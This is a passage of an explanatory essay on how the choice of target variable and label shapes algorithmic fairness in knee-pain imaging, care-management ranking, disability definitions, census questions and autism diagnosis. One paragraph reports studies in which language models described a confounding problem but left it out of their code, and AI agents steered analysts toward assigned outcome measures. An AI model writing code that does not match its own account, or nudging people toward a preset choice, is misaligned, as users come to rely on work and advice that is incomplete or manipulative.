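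The team used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. Patients had answered a questionnaire that scores pain in each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The team trained a neural network on 25,049 images from 2,877 patients to predict that score from the X-ray alone. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features, to steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. They then tested it on 1,295 other patients.

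They asked how much of the gap in pain remained between patients with the same grade, and then between patients with the same prediction from the network.

| Gap in average pain score | With no adjustment | Same grade | Same network prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

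The grade accounted for 0.9 points (9%) of the 10.6-point difference in pain scores between Black and other patients, while the network accounted for 4.5 points (43%). Neither predicted an individual's pain well. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade explained 10%.

The team also simulated who would be considered for a knee replacement, assuming that surgeons look for both severe pain and a high grade. Replacing the grade with the network's prediction, while keeping the number of knees counted as severe the same, raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%.

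### What else an X-ray reveals

A patient's pain score reflects more than the knee. The network saw only the X-ray, so it could not use a patient's stress directly, but an X-ray can hold clues to who the patient is and where it was taken. For example, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer and refried beans, with AUROCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Dartmouth Health, which led the work, reports that the X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same source that the pain study used. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), another network was more than 95% accurate at identifying the clinic where each X-ray was taken. Hill and colleagues found that they could not simply remove such clues by preprocessing the images.

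This matters for the 43% because a network that had only learned to guess race from the image would predict more pain for Black patients. Comparing patients with equal predictions would then shrink the racial gap in pain without revealing anything about their knees.

The pain researchers tested for this. Their predictions still tracked pain after they adjusted for race, income and education. They also trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on mixed samples of the same size explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of knees in a mixed sample, but a sceptic could attribute some of it to clues about race. When they trained on four of the five clinics and tested on the fifth,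 the network explained 31% of the gap, compared with 7% for the grade. So the grade very probably misses some painful damage, but nobody knows how much of the 43% is due to damage.

The surgery simulation shows who would qualify for an operation, but the study could not test whether those people would do better after one. Doctors can find out whether a knee hurts by asking the patient, so the prediction adds something only if a new joint would relieve the pain that shows in the image, and testing that needs a trial. The same objection applies to the grade, because at the time of the study no trial had shown that the benefit of knee replacement depends on how the X-ray looks.

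Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, found the same mismatch in ordinary hospital patients. They took the records of 20,030 patients at Emory, an American health system, and used a clustering algorithm to group patients who were similar in age, arthritis grade, pain and other conditions.

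| Group | Average grade | Typical pain (0 to 10) | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, with the most joint damage | 2.9 | 4.0 | 29% |
| Younger, often with an old injury | 1.7 | 3.9 | 31% |
| Pain out of proportion to damage | 2.5 | 8.1 | 54% |

Race was not an input to the clustering. Patients in the third group had a lower rate of knee replacement than those in the first, even after adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race. The analysis confirms that the people whom the grade serves worst are disproportionately Black. It cannot show whether their pain starts in the knee, because the only measure of damage was the grade, which a model assigned in these records.

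### Choosing surgery as the target

Knee images can also be used to predict who will have a joint replaced. *A Progressive Risk Formulation* cites models that predicted replacement within five years with an AUROC of 0.85 from X-rays and 0.89 from MRI scans. *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI* (Schiratti, Dubois and colleagues, 2021) reports lower AUROCs on scans from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, with 0.65 for further narrowing of the joint over a year and 0.72 for pain.

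A higher AUROC does not make surgery the better target. Surgery happens when a patient seeks it, a surgeon offers it and someone pays, and surgeons are more likely to operate on knees with high grades. In the pain study's data, the odds of knee surgery were 22% lower for Black patients. A model that predicts surgery accurately will therefore predict less surgery for them, whatever the state of their knees.

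*Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* leaves the grade out of the model's inputs so that the model can work without an expert's assessment. But the model predicts surgeons' decisions, and the surgeons could still take the grade into account. The model also receives the patient's race, so it could learn any racial difference in surgery rates directly.

Predicting pain instead of grade can correct the omissions of a scale built on one population, but it also brings in the judgement that a knee is as bad as it feels. That judgement suits someone deciding who needs help climbing the stairs, but not a company testing a drug to stop cartilage loss, because a patient whose joint is wearing out painlessly would rank low.

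### An algorithm that predicted cost

Two members of the pain team had already studied a larger case. American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated health problems extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so software ranks the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used ranking algorithm at an academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% as candidates for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

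The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical cost over the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

It did not when judged by health. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and blood sugar at the same score. This is because their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for this gap, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Because of the gap, the more accurately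 a model predicted cost, the more it would understate Black patients' needs.

The researchers estimated how many Black patients the bias kept out by simulating a swap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The proportion of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used conditions the patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance, so it overstates what a better target could achieve in practice.

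### Three targets for the same patients

A more realistic test compared three new models, trained in the same way on the same data but each with a different target. The table describes the patients each model ranked in its top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
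| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top 3%, but the costs that the top 3% accounted for fell by about a quarter. An insurer that wants to save money could defend predicting total cost, and a doctor who wants to reach the sickest people could defend predicting chronic conditions.

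Doctors reviewing the scores did little to correct them. Of the people who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

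Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the three targets with a different method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. They estimated how many examples a small network needs to learn what the high-risk patients in each group look like. If the numbers differ, the patients a target marks as high-risk are probably different kinds of people in each group. The network needed about 40% more examples for one group than for the other when the target was total cost, while the difference for chronic conditions could have been due to chance.

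This is weaker support than a replication in new patients. Obermeyer and colleagues could release only a synthetic copy of their confidential records, and the 2025 analysis used public data, so it presumably relied on that copy. The method also favours whichever target makes the two groups look most alike. If one group really had more of some disease, that target could be the wrong one.

A count of chronic conditions also differs from health need. It gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure, and it relies on diagnosis codes, which Jeong and colleagues found to miss many people with abnormal blood tests. If Black patients see doctors less often, the new target will miss some of their conditions too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes quantities that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that someone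 could measure but usually doesn't, such as health need assessed in detail. Having a nurse assess every patient would give better data than insurance claims, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the needs of a lonely patient with diabetes against those of a well-supported patient with cancer.

### Need or benefit

The programmes in Obermeyer and colleagues' study relied on the assumption that people with the greatest needs would gain the most from extra care. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, tested an alternative among 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Some clinics ranked patients by predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while others switched to ranking them by how much care management was predicted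 to reduce that risk.

The two rankings shared only 20.4% of the patients in their top thirds, no more than one would expect from two unrelated lists. Ranking by risk favoured people with many chronic conditions and a history of hospital visits, while ranking by benefit favoured people with fewer conditions whose insurer had refused a prescription, or who were not taking their medicines or had recently lost reliable access to food. Clinics that ranked by benefit had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months, against an expected 188.

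A drop of about half is surprisingly large, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. The clinics were not assigned at random, and all but one of the researchers worked for the company that ran the programme. The overall drop also doesn't quite match the drop among the patients the care teams reached. Those patients made up 31% of the total, and their drop was 208 visits, so if the rest gained nothing, the overall drop should have been about 64. Chance could explain the mismatch, but so could some other change at the clinics that switched.

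Even if the result holds, a hospital would have to decide whether to accept that ranking patients by benefit can move help away from the sickest, because they are too ill for a care coordinator to make much difference. Ranking by chronic conditions moves help toward them. More data would show how many hospital visits to expect under each policy, but choosing between them is a judgment about who has the strongest claim to the programme's help.

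### When a language model picks the target

Past care can also distort a target. Suppose two groups of patients each have a 40% risk of emergency admission without help. Half of each group joins a care programme, which cuts the risk to 20% for participants in the first group but does nothing for those in the second. The records then show admission rates of 30% and 40%. A model trained on them would rank the first group as lower risk, and a clinic that followed the ranking would take help away from the people who benefit from it. One remedy is to train only on patients outside the programme, provided the records capture why some people joined and others didn't.

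Analysts increasingly ask language models to write this kind of code. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic prediction tasks in healthcare, child welfare and employment. Without guidance, none of the six older models' healthcare answers dealt with the problem, and 2% of the five newer models' answers did. In 40% of the newer models' healthcare answers, the text mentioned the problem but the code did not deal with it. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the method, the success rate was at least 99%. For the newer models, a plain description of how the programme affected outcomes was nearly always enough.

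People may not notice the omission. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which researchers randomly assigned AI agents an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the expert analysts working with them chose the assigned measure.

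## Disability as diagnosis, function or social barrier

The care-management programmes ranked patients by medical need. Eligibility for many other programmes, including job quotas, cash benefits and paid help at home, depends on whether someone is disabled. Their rules have to define disability, but activists, doctors, statisticians and philosophers define it in incompatible ways.

An impairment is a loss or difference in a bodily or mental function, such as deafness or a missing leg. A disability is a limitation in what a person can do or take part in. Theorists disagree about whether disability comes from the impairment, from the person's surroundings or from both. They also disagree about whether it is bad for the person who has it.

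### The medical model

In *Disability*, Savulescu and Kahane (2011) describe the medical model as the beliefs that disabilities are departures from normal human functioning, that they are harmful for that reason, and that people should generally try to prevent or correct them. This model goes further than Boorse's theory of disease, because Boorse allowed that a departure from normal function might do no harm.

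Few people defend the medical model by name. Oliver (1990), in *The Individual and Social Models of Disability*, denied that it existed. He wrote instead of an "individual model", which locates the problem in the person and includes medical control. Oliver, a British academic who taught social workers, objected that doctors learn to treat illness, while disability is a long-term social state that they can't cure. Yet doctors were deciding where disabled people should live, whether they should work, and which schools and benefits they should have. He also thought that doctors used the aim of making people as normal as possible to justify painful surgery and rehabilitation, regardless of the harm to the patient.

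A defender of the medical approach can reply that some limitations respond to treatment. A person with epilepsy needs a drug that stops the seizures, and no change in society would replace it. Oliver accepted much of this. He thought doctors should stabilise a disabled person's initial condition and treat any illnesses, including those that cause disability. He objected to letting doctors' opinions also settle matters, such as schooling, on which they had no special knowledge.

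### The social model

The social model grew out of an argument between two British groups, which met in November 1975. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS) wanted disabled people to run their own campaigns. The Disability Alliance, a federation of organisations, wanted the state to pay disabled people an income. The two groups' *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976) summarises the meeting and includes a commentary from each side.

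The union defined impairment as lacking all or part of a limb, or having a defective limb, organ or mechanism of the body. It defined disability as the disadvantage or restriction that people with physical impairments face because society takes little or no account of them. Disability, it wrote, is "something imposed on top of our impairments". On this view, a woman in a wheelchair who can't reach a third-floor office is disabled by the missing lift. The union's own example was people with mildly poor sight, who are no poorer than their neighbours because society does not exclude people who wear glasses as it excludes people who are blind.

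The union concluded that disabled people were poor mainly because society shut them out of paid work, and out of the schooling, transport and housing that make work possible. It criticised the Alliance's income campaign partly because the campaign would lead to detailed assessments of how each person performed everyday activities, which the union argued drew attention away from the social cause of poverty.

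Pain and fatigue are the main difficulty for the social model. The activist Liz Crow (1992), in *Renewing The Social Model Of Disability*, called the model her mainstay but argued that disabled people had come to pretend that impairment didn't matter. Skin colour and sexuality cause no suffering in themselves, she wrote, so the struggle of other civil rights movements can end with equality. Many disabled people would still be in pain after every barrier had been removed, and pain can restrict someone so much that external barriers become irrelevant.

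Crow wanted to keep the union's definition of disability but study impairment alongside it. Disability and impairment can change independently. A wheelchair user who leaves an adapted home for a holiday meets new barriers though their body hasn't changed, and someone whose impairment disappears may still be held back by the poor schooling they had as a child. Each can also worsen the other, as when a ramp is so steep that using it causes pain.

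Defenders of the model reply that society can also do something about pain. Baldwinson (2016), in *The Social Model on Disabled People’s Pain and Fatigue, some thoughts*, points to rest breaks, shared workloads and better-funded social care, while accepting that people will still have their impairments. The website Who Cares? proposes a "Social Model 2.0", in which many barriers are inside the body but the disabled person should not have to deal with them alone. Others claim less for the model. Colin Barnes, in *Implementing the social model*, reports that both Oliver and Vic Finkelstein, one of the union's speakers in 1975, regarded it as an aid to understanding, not a theory of disability. This view protects the model from counterexamples such as pain, but it does not determine who should count as disabled.

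### The World Health Organization's framework

The World Health Organization approved the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF) in 2001. It describes a person at three levels: the body's functions and structures, the activities the person can carry out, and the person's participation in areas of life such as work. The ICF uses "disability" for problems at any of these levels, so the term includes impairments, which the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation had defined separately from disability. Separate codes record whether features of the person's surroundings help or act as barriers.

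The ICF also separates capacity, what someone can do in a standard setting without help, from performance, what they do in their actual surroundings. A deaf woman may have little capacity to follow a spoken meeting but perform perfectly in meetings at an office where everyone signs. The gap between the two ratings shows how much her surroundings matter, which neither a hearing test nor a list of barriers would do.

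Supporters of the social model can object that the ICF still starts from a person's health and treats the surroundings as an extra, though it does let an assessor record that the main problem is the building. A harder problem is that the ICF grades difficulty from none to complete without saying at which grade a person becomes disabled. Its defenders can answer that different uses need different cut-offs, since a person may need a ramp but not a pension. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer still has to choose a cut-off, and so faces Schwartz's line-drawing problem again.

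### Whether disability makes a life go worse

Savulescu and Kahane proposed a "welfarist" account of disability that does not depend on what is normal. They define a disability as a stable physical or psychological property that significantly reduces a person's wellbeing in given circumstances, not counting any reduction caused by other people's prejudice.

On this view, short sight, dyslexia and a tendency to allergies are mild disabilities, poor impulse control may be a worse one than a missing arm, and everyone has some disability. Whether a trait is a disability also depends on circumstances. A body that stores fat easily is an advantage where food is scarce, but a disadvantage where food is plentiful and people move little. Savulescu and Kahane think that deafness is usually a disability, because deaf people can't hear music or alarms and because most of the world communicates by speech.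 They say it might be a trivial one for someone who lives entirely within a well-resourced deaf community. For a deaf adult whose plans all depend on being deaf, hearing could even be the disability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* objects that a definition of disability should not settle in advance whether disability is harmful. Savulescu and Kahane reply that the everyday word already implies something bad, so it would be odd to call a condition a disability and then ask whether it is bad. They add that their account leaves open which conditions reduce wellbeing. Their first point is weak, since many disabled activists ask that question. The second is better, because it makes the dispute about deafness depend on how deaf people's lives go, which researchers can study.

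Lawmakers would also object that if everyone is disabled, the category can't pick out the people a law should protect. Savulescu and Kahane would presumably protect people in proportion to how disabled they are, which again requires someone to choose a threshold. Their definition also requires separating prejudice from other social causes. They argue that not every arrangement designed for hearing people is unjust, so someone would have to decide case by case which arrangements are unjust before labelling anyone.

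In *Disability minority difference*, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009) looked for a way to treat disability as just another way of being different without relying on the social model. She calls the result the mere-difference view, which holds that disability makes people different but does not by itself make them worse off. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes (2016) says that nobody thinks disabled people are never harmed, and she accepts that disability now goes along with poverty, unemployment and isolation.

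Critics of Barnes argue that if disability is only a difference, it must be acceptable to cause it and wrong to cure it. In *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability*, Barnes (2014) argues that neither follows. She says causing disability can be wrong for many reasons, including a lack of consent and the stigma the person will face, and sees no need for one reason that covers every case. She adds that the critics' argument works only for someone who already believes disability is bad. *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* argues that her defence fails, and Kahane and Savulescu think she has missed the obvious explanation of why causing disability is wrong, which is that disability reduces wellbeing.

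Blinding a stranger is wrong whether disability reduces wellbeing or is a mere difference, so examples like that can't decide between the two views. The views have different implications when nobody's consent is at stake. Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a deaf couple who wanted a deaf child, chose a sperm donor with five generations of inherited deafness in his family. If deafness reduces wellbeing, that was a reason against their choice, though not necessarily a decisive one. Any reason against it would need a different basis if deafness is a mere difference.

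Barnes's strongest argument is that people have often been wrong, and done serious harm, when they dismissed what marginalised groups said about their own lives, as they did with gay people in the 1950s. She also cites research in which non-disabled people were very bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are. A dataset in which non-disabled raters judge disabled people's quality of life would therefore contain predictable errors.

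Disabled people's reports about their current lives may still not settle the dispute. *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* restates the opposing view as the claim that a person will probably be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. Someone could accept this about present-day society and still agree with Barnes, whose claim is about what disability does by itself.

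### Four records of the same three people

These theories suggest different ways to record disability. The medical model leads to diagnosis codes, the ICF to questions about difficulty with everyday tasks, and Barnes's argument about testimony to asking people whether they consider themselves disabled. Governments also keep lists of people who receive disability benefits because an official decided they met a legal definition. None of these four sources includes the missing lift, so a dataset built from any of them leaves out what the union considered the cause of disability, unless someone adds information about each person's surroundings.

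The table shows how each source would probably label three imaginary people of working age. The first two have jobs. The benefit pays people who can't work.

| Source | Deaf signer in a signing workplace | Person with controlled epilepsy | Person with fluctuating fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | Disabled | Disabled, if the code list includes epilepsy | Depends on whether a doctor has made a diagnosis |
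| Difficulty with tasks | Disabled | Not disabled | Depends on the wording, the cut-off and the day |
| Benefit | Not disabled | Not disabled | Depends on the assessor |
| Self-identification | Often not disabled | Either | Either |

Any doctor would give the deaf signer a diagnostic code for hearing loss, and she would truthfully report that she can't hear. She earns a salary, so she receives no out-of-work benefit, and like Duchesneau and McCullough she may say that deafness is not a disability. Under the social model she is not disabled at work, but she may be at a bank where nobody signs.

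A man with epilepsy has had no seizures since he started taking tablets. He sees, hears, walks and washes without difficulty, so questions about everyday tasks would not identify him as disabled. Employers may still refuse to hire him once they learn of the diagnosis. A dataset for measuring discrimination would need to include him, but one for planning home care would not.

The person with fatigue is the hardest to label, because fatigue affects every function at once and changes over time. A woman who can climb the stairs once but not three times could truthfully answer yes or no when asked if she can climb stairs. People in the focus groups for DRILL UK's *Energy Impairment and Disability* (2020) described rationing their energy through the day and said their fatigue did not fit the usual idea of a disability.

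A developer who trained a model on diagnosis codes and tested it against benefit records would count the deaf signer and the man with epilepsy as false alarms, even though both sets of records are correct. The codes record their diagnoses, while the benefit records show whether the state supports them because they can't work.

### Counting disabled Americans

The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey supplies many local statistics and affects how the government distributes money. According to Ladner's *Disability Community Successfully Fights Changes in U.S. Census American Community Survey*, its disability question focused on conditions such as blindness and deafness until 2008. Since then the bureau has asked six yes-or-no questions about hearing, seeing, thinking, walking, self-care and living independently. Anyone with at least one "yes" counts as disabled.

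In October 2023 the bureau proposed replacing them with a version of the Washington Group Short Set, a questionnaire from a United Nations expert group that more than 90 countries have used in censuses and surveys. The new version would add a question about communication, and people would answer each question with "no difficulty", "some difficulty", "a lot of difficulty" or "cannot do at all". Only people who gave one of the last two answers to at least one question would count as disabled.

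The bureau had already tested the change. Steinweg, Young and colleagues (2023) describe the trial in *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report*. The bureau randomly divided 120,000 addresses into three equal groups and gave one group the current questions and another the proposed ones. Newser's *After Backlash, Census Bureau Halts Disability Changes* gives the result for a looser cut-off.

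| Questions | Who counts as disabled | People counted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Anyone who answers "yes" at least once | 139 |
| Proposed | Anyone with "a lot of difficulty" or worse | 81 |
| Proposed | Anyone with "some difficulty" or worse | 317 |

The proposal would have cut the share of people counted as disabled by about 42%, from 13.9% to 8.1%. The last two rows come from the same people's answers, so the almost fourfold difference in the count comes from moving the cut-off by one step.

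The wording helps explain the drop. In a presentation for the bureau, Young compares the two versions. The current self-care question is whether the person has difficulty dressing or bathing. A man who struggles with buttons can answer "yes" and be counted. Under the proposal, he would probably choose "some difficulty" and not be counted. The current walking question already specifies "serious difficulty", so its cut-off is closer to the proposed one.

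The bureau also called households again to check whether their answers were consistent. Compared with the current questions, the proposed questions generally led fewer people to change classification with the strict cut-off and more with the loose one. Differences in prevalence alone would produce that order. If people answered at random, at the rates in the table, about 15% would change classification under the strict cut-off, 24% under the current questions and 43% under the loose cut-off. The index of inconsistency corrects for this, much as kappa corrects for chance agreement. On that index, the proposed questions were sometimes worse than the current ones and sometimes not detectably different.

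The trial therefore gave little reason to think that the new answers were more reliable. The case for the new questions was instead that they would allow comparisons with other countries and that they treat difficulty as a matter of degree, as the ICF does. Officials had also agreed beforehand that they might accept lower reliability, because earlier evaluations had found the questions valid. A committee from several federal agencies recommended the change with the strict cut-off.

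Most of the more than 12,000 comments were critical. DREDF, an American disability rights organisation, says that over 90% of the comments not based on a template opposed the change. CCD (2023), a coalition of disability groups, pointed out that a person with "some difficulty" in two or more areas would not count as disabled. Many people with fatigue fit that description. Others feared losing services and funding, or being unable to compare figures from before and after 2025. Newsday (2024) reported advocates' warnings about housing and other resources.

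In February 2024, Census Bureau director Robert Santos announced in *Next Steps on the American Community Survey Disability Questions* (2024) that the survey would keep its current disability questions for 2025. After a meeting with disability groups that autumn, he extended the commitment to 2026, according to Disability Scoop's *Census Hits Pause On Revising Disability Questions* (2024). The Coalition on Human Needs' *Census Bureau updates on disability community stakeholders* adds that the bureau had neither adopted nor rejected the proposed changes. The commitment does not cover surveys after 2026.

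A lower count does not by itself show that the proposed questions are wrong. Steinweg and colleagues say the government collects these figures to see whether disabled people can take a full part in society and to estimate how many are eligible for services. A strict cut-off may suit a service for people who can't wash or dress. It works less well for measuring participation, because an employer can turn away someone who has only some difficulty. The government's main health survey, the National Health Interview Survey, already uses the Washington Group questions. A developer who combined its data with the American Community Survey's would have a "disability" column with two meanings.

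### Disability by diagnosis in Brazil

Brazil's inclusion law of 2015 defines disability by how impairments interact with barriers, but legislators keep proposing to grant disability status by diagnosis alone. De Almeida (2026), writing from the Brazilian Senate's occupational health service, argues against this in *Indiscriminate characterization of persons with disabilities*. The status is valuable because companies with 100 or more employees must reserve 2% to 5% of their jobs for disabled people or workers who have completed rehabilitation, and public employers reserve posts too.

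A 2021 federal law classed sight in only one eye as a disability. A decree issued the same day requires an assessment of each person's functioning, but de Almeida says officials often overlook it. He fears that employers filling a quota will choose applicants with sight in one eye, who usually need no adjustments, over those who are nearly blind.

His main example is a candidate for a public post who had keratoconus, a disease that distorts the front of the eye. A Brazilian formula for two-eyed vision gives the better eye three times the weight of the worse one. Someone with one perfect eye and one blind eye scores (3 × 100 + 0) / 4 = 75%. The candidate scored about 40%, could not wear his special lenses for long, and no longer met the eyesight standard for renewing his driving licence. He did not qualify for a reserved post, but a person with one good eye could.

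The example shows that a list of diagnoses can rank two people in the wrong order. It is weaker evidence that assessment would rank them correctly, because the formula also measures eyesight rather than what someone can do at work. De Almeida's own discussion of fibromyalgia, a syndrome of widespread pain, gives a reason to worry about assessors. No laboratory test or scan confirms the syndrome, physical signs are often absent, and doctors sometimes underestimate patients' complaints, especially when examining them for legal purposes. Granting status by diagnosis would protect these patients from sceptical assessors. A 2025 federal law instead requires a team from several professions to assess each person with fibromyalgia.

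The sharpest dispute is over autism. Federal law recognises it as a disability, and a court case concerns whether autistic people who apply for a cash benefit must still be assessed. Autistic people's needs vary widely, and some describe autism as a natural difference (neurodiversity). An association of public prosecutors opposes dropping the assessment. It argues that a diagnosis does not show what barriers a person faces, and it counted about 60 bills that would extend disability status to other diagnoses, including diabetes and Crohn's disease.

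The prosecutors call this a defence of the social model, but the union that introduced the model objected to assessing individuals at all. Both positions make sense for their purposes. A ramp helps everyone who needs it without anyone having to identify them, but a reserved job or a monthly payment has to go to a particular person. When a benefit is limited, someone has to decide who gets it, based on either a doctor's diagnosis or an assessor's score.

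These laws also change the labels for models trained on Brazilian records. A woman who lost an eye in 2015 could have officially become disabled in 2021 even though her sight, work and surroundings had not changed.

### Setting home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for aides who help disabled and older people to wash, dress, eat and get out of bed, so that they can live at home. Nurses used to assess each person and set the weekly hours by judgement. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to set the hours from the assessment.

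A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire. The algorithm used about 60 of the answers, such as what medical conditions and treatments the person had and whether they needed help eating or using the toilet. It sorted people into groups and assigned each group a number of hours. The method, called Resource Utilization Groups, came from research on which kinds of patient use similar amounts of care. Like the algorithm that ranked patients by cost, it was therefore based on the care people had received, which may differ from the care they needed.

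Some people gained hours of help and others lost many. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 on Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose help fell from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition had not improved. The nurse could not explain the cut or change it. Small details in the assessment answers could matter a great deal. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

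Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued for the recipients, and the litigation also exposed mistakes in the software. The version in use did not account for diabetes properly, and it handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which mostly reduced people's hours. A programmer could correct both errors, but that would not have shown whether 32 hours was enough for someone who can't get out of bed alone.

The courts ruled mainly on procedure. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state's letters did not properly explain to recipients why it was cutting their hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order that temporarily stopped officials from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. In May 2018 a county judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. Arkansas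 later moved to a different assessment system.

No judge had to decide how many hours of care a person with cerebral palsy needs. A state could announce the same algorithm properly, explain each reduction in a clear letter, and still leave someone in bed until noon. To check for that, officials would have to follow up with recipients to find out what they could no longer do. None of the 60 answers recorded this.

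## Autism and AI diagnostic aids

Brazilian prosecutors opposed granting benefits on an autism diagnosis alone, partly because autistic people need very different amounts of help. Psychiatrists class autism as a developmental disorder that combines restricted or repetitive behaviour, such as insisting on the same route every day, with lasting difficulty in social communication. Some autistic people live alone and hold demanding jobs, while others never learn to speak.

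No blood test or scan detects autism, so clinicians diagnose it from behaviour. Specialists often interview the parents at length and use the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), in which an examiner plays and talks with the child for an hour or more. According to *Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement* (2023), American children with signs of autism often wait more than a year for a diagnosis. Companies now sell AI aids meant to shorten that wait. They test these aids against clinicians' diagnoses, which depend on the criteria in use at the time.

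### What the manuals changed

Most clinicians follow either the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM) or the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). Suppose a six-year-old girl speaks fluently and does well at school, but she can't keep a conversation going, rarely uses gestures or eye contact, and has no friends. She insists on doing everything in the same order, and the noise of a hand dryer makes her scream.

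| Manual | Rule | Her probable label |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-III (1980) | Every criterion, including gross deficits in language | Not infantile autism |
| DSM-III-R (1987) | At least 8 of 16 symptoms | Depends on whether the clinician counts eight |
| DSM-IV (1994) | At least 6 of 12 symptoms for autistic disorder; a separate diagnosis, Asperger's disorder, for people without a language delay | Asperger's disorder |
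| DSM-5 (2013) | All three social difficulties and at least two of four kinds of repetitive behaviour | Autism spectrum disorder |
| ICD-11 (in use from 2022) | Difficulties of both kinds, with no set number of symptoms | Autism spectrum disorder |

DSM-5 merged autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and a residual category for unclear cases into one diagnosis, so the name "autism" covered many more people. It also made unusual reactions to sound, touch and other sensations one of the four kinds of repetitive behaviour. But the symptom criteria became stricter. DSM-IV allowed 2,027 combinations of symptoms for autistic disorder, while DSM-5 allows only 11. Whether DSM-5 widened autism depends on whether one compares it with the old autistic disorder or with all three diagnoses it replaced.

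ICD-11 is looser because it sets no minimum number of symptoms. Kamp-Becker (2024), in *Autism spectrum disorder in ICD-11*, counts 19 examples of social difficulty and 16 of repetitive behaviour, and argues that one of each is enough for a diagnosis, which would give 19 × 16 = 304 minimal combinations. Her example is a child who struggles to keep friends and is preoccupied with media. Her argument overstates the problem, since ICD-11 also requires the difficulties to be persistent and the behaviour to be "clearly atypical or excessive".

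Kamp-Becker's stronger objection concerns people who hide their difficulties. Under ICD-11, a clinician can diagnose autism in someone who functions adequately through exceptional effort and whose early symptoms became apparent only in retrospect. She argues that no observation could then count against the diagnosis. Under DSM-5, by contrast, a report of ordinary friendships and good nonverbal communication in childhood rules autism out. A defender of ICD-11 can reply that the effort is itself a difficulty, and that a clinician can ask about it. But the clinician would then rely on the person's own account, which a model that analyses only behaviour does not have.

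### Better recognition or a looser category

In 2000, about 1 in 150 American children had an autism diagnosis. The figure for eight-year-olds is now 1 in 31. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* (Croce and Fusaro, 2026) attributes most of the rise to nonbiological causes, including broader criteria, less stigma and better detection. It cites a Danish analysis that attributed about 60% of Denmark's increase to changes in reporting. Those changes included new diagnostic criteria and the inclusion of outpatients, so the 60% combines the effects of a looser category and better recognition.

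Croce and Fusaro accept that doctors long missed autism in women, people from minorities and people who had learned to hide their difficulties. But they argue that clinics now also diagnose autism in adults whose problems are better explained by trauma, a personality disorder or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), often from questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. They concede that nobody has yet rigorously shown that this is happening. The American counts are weak evidence for it, because they cover eight-year-olds and the concern is mainly about adults.

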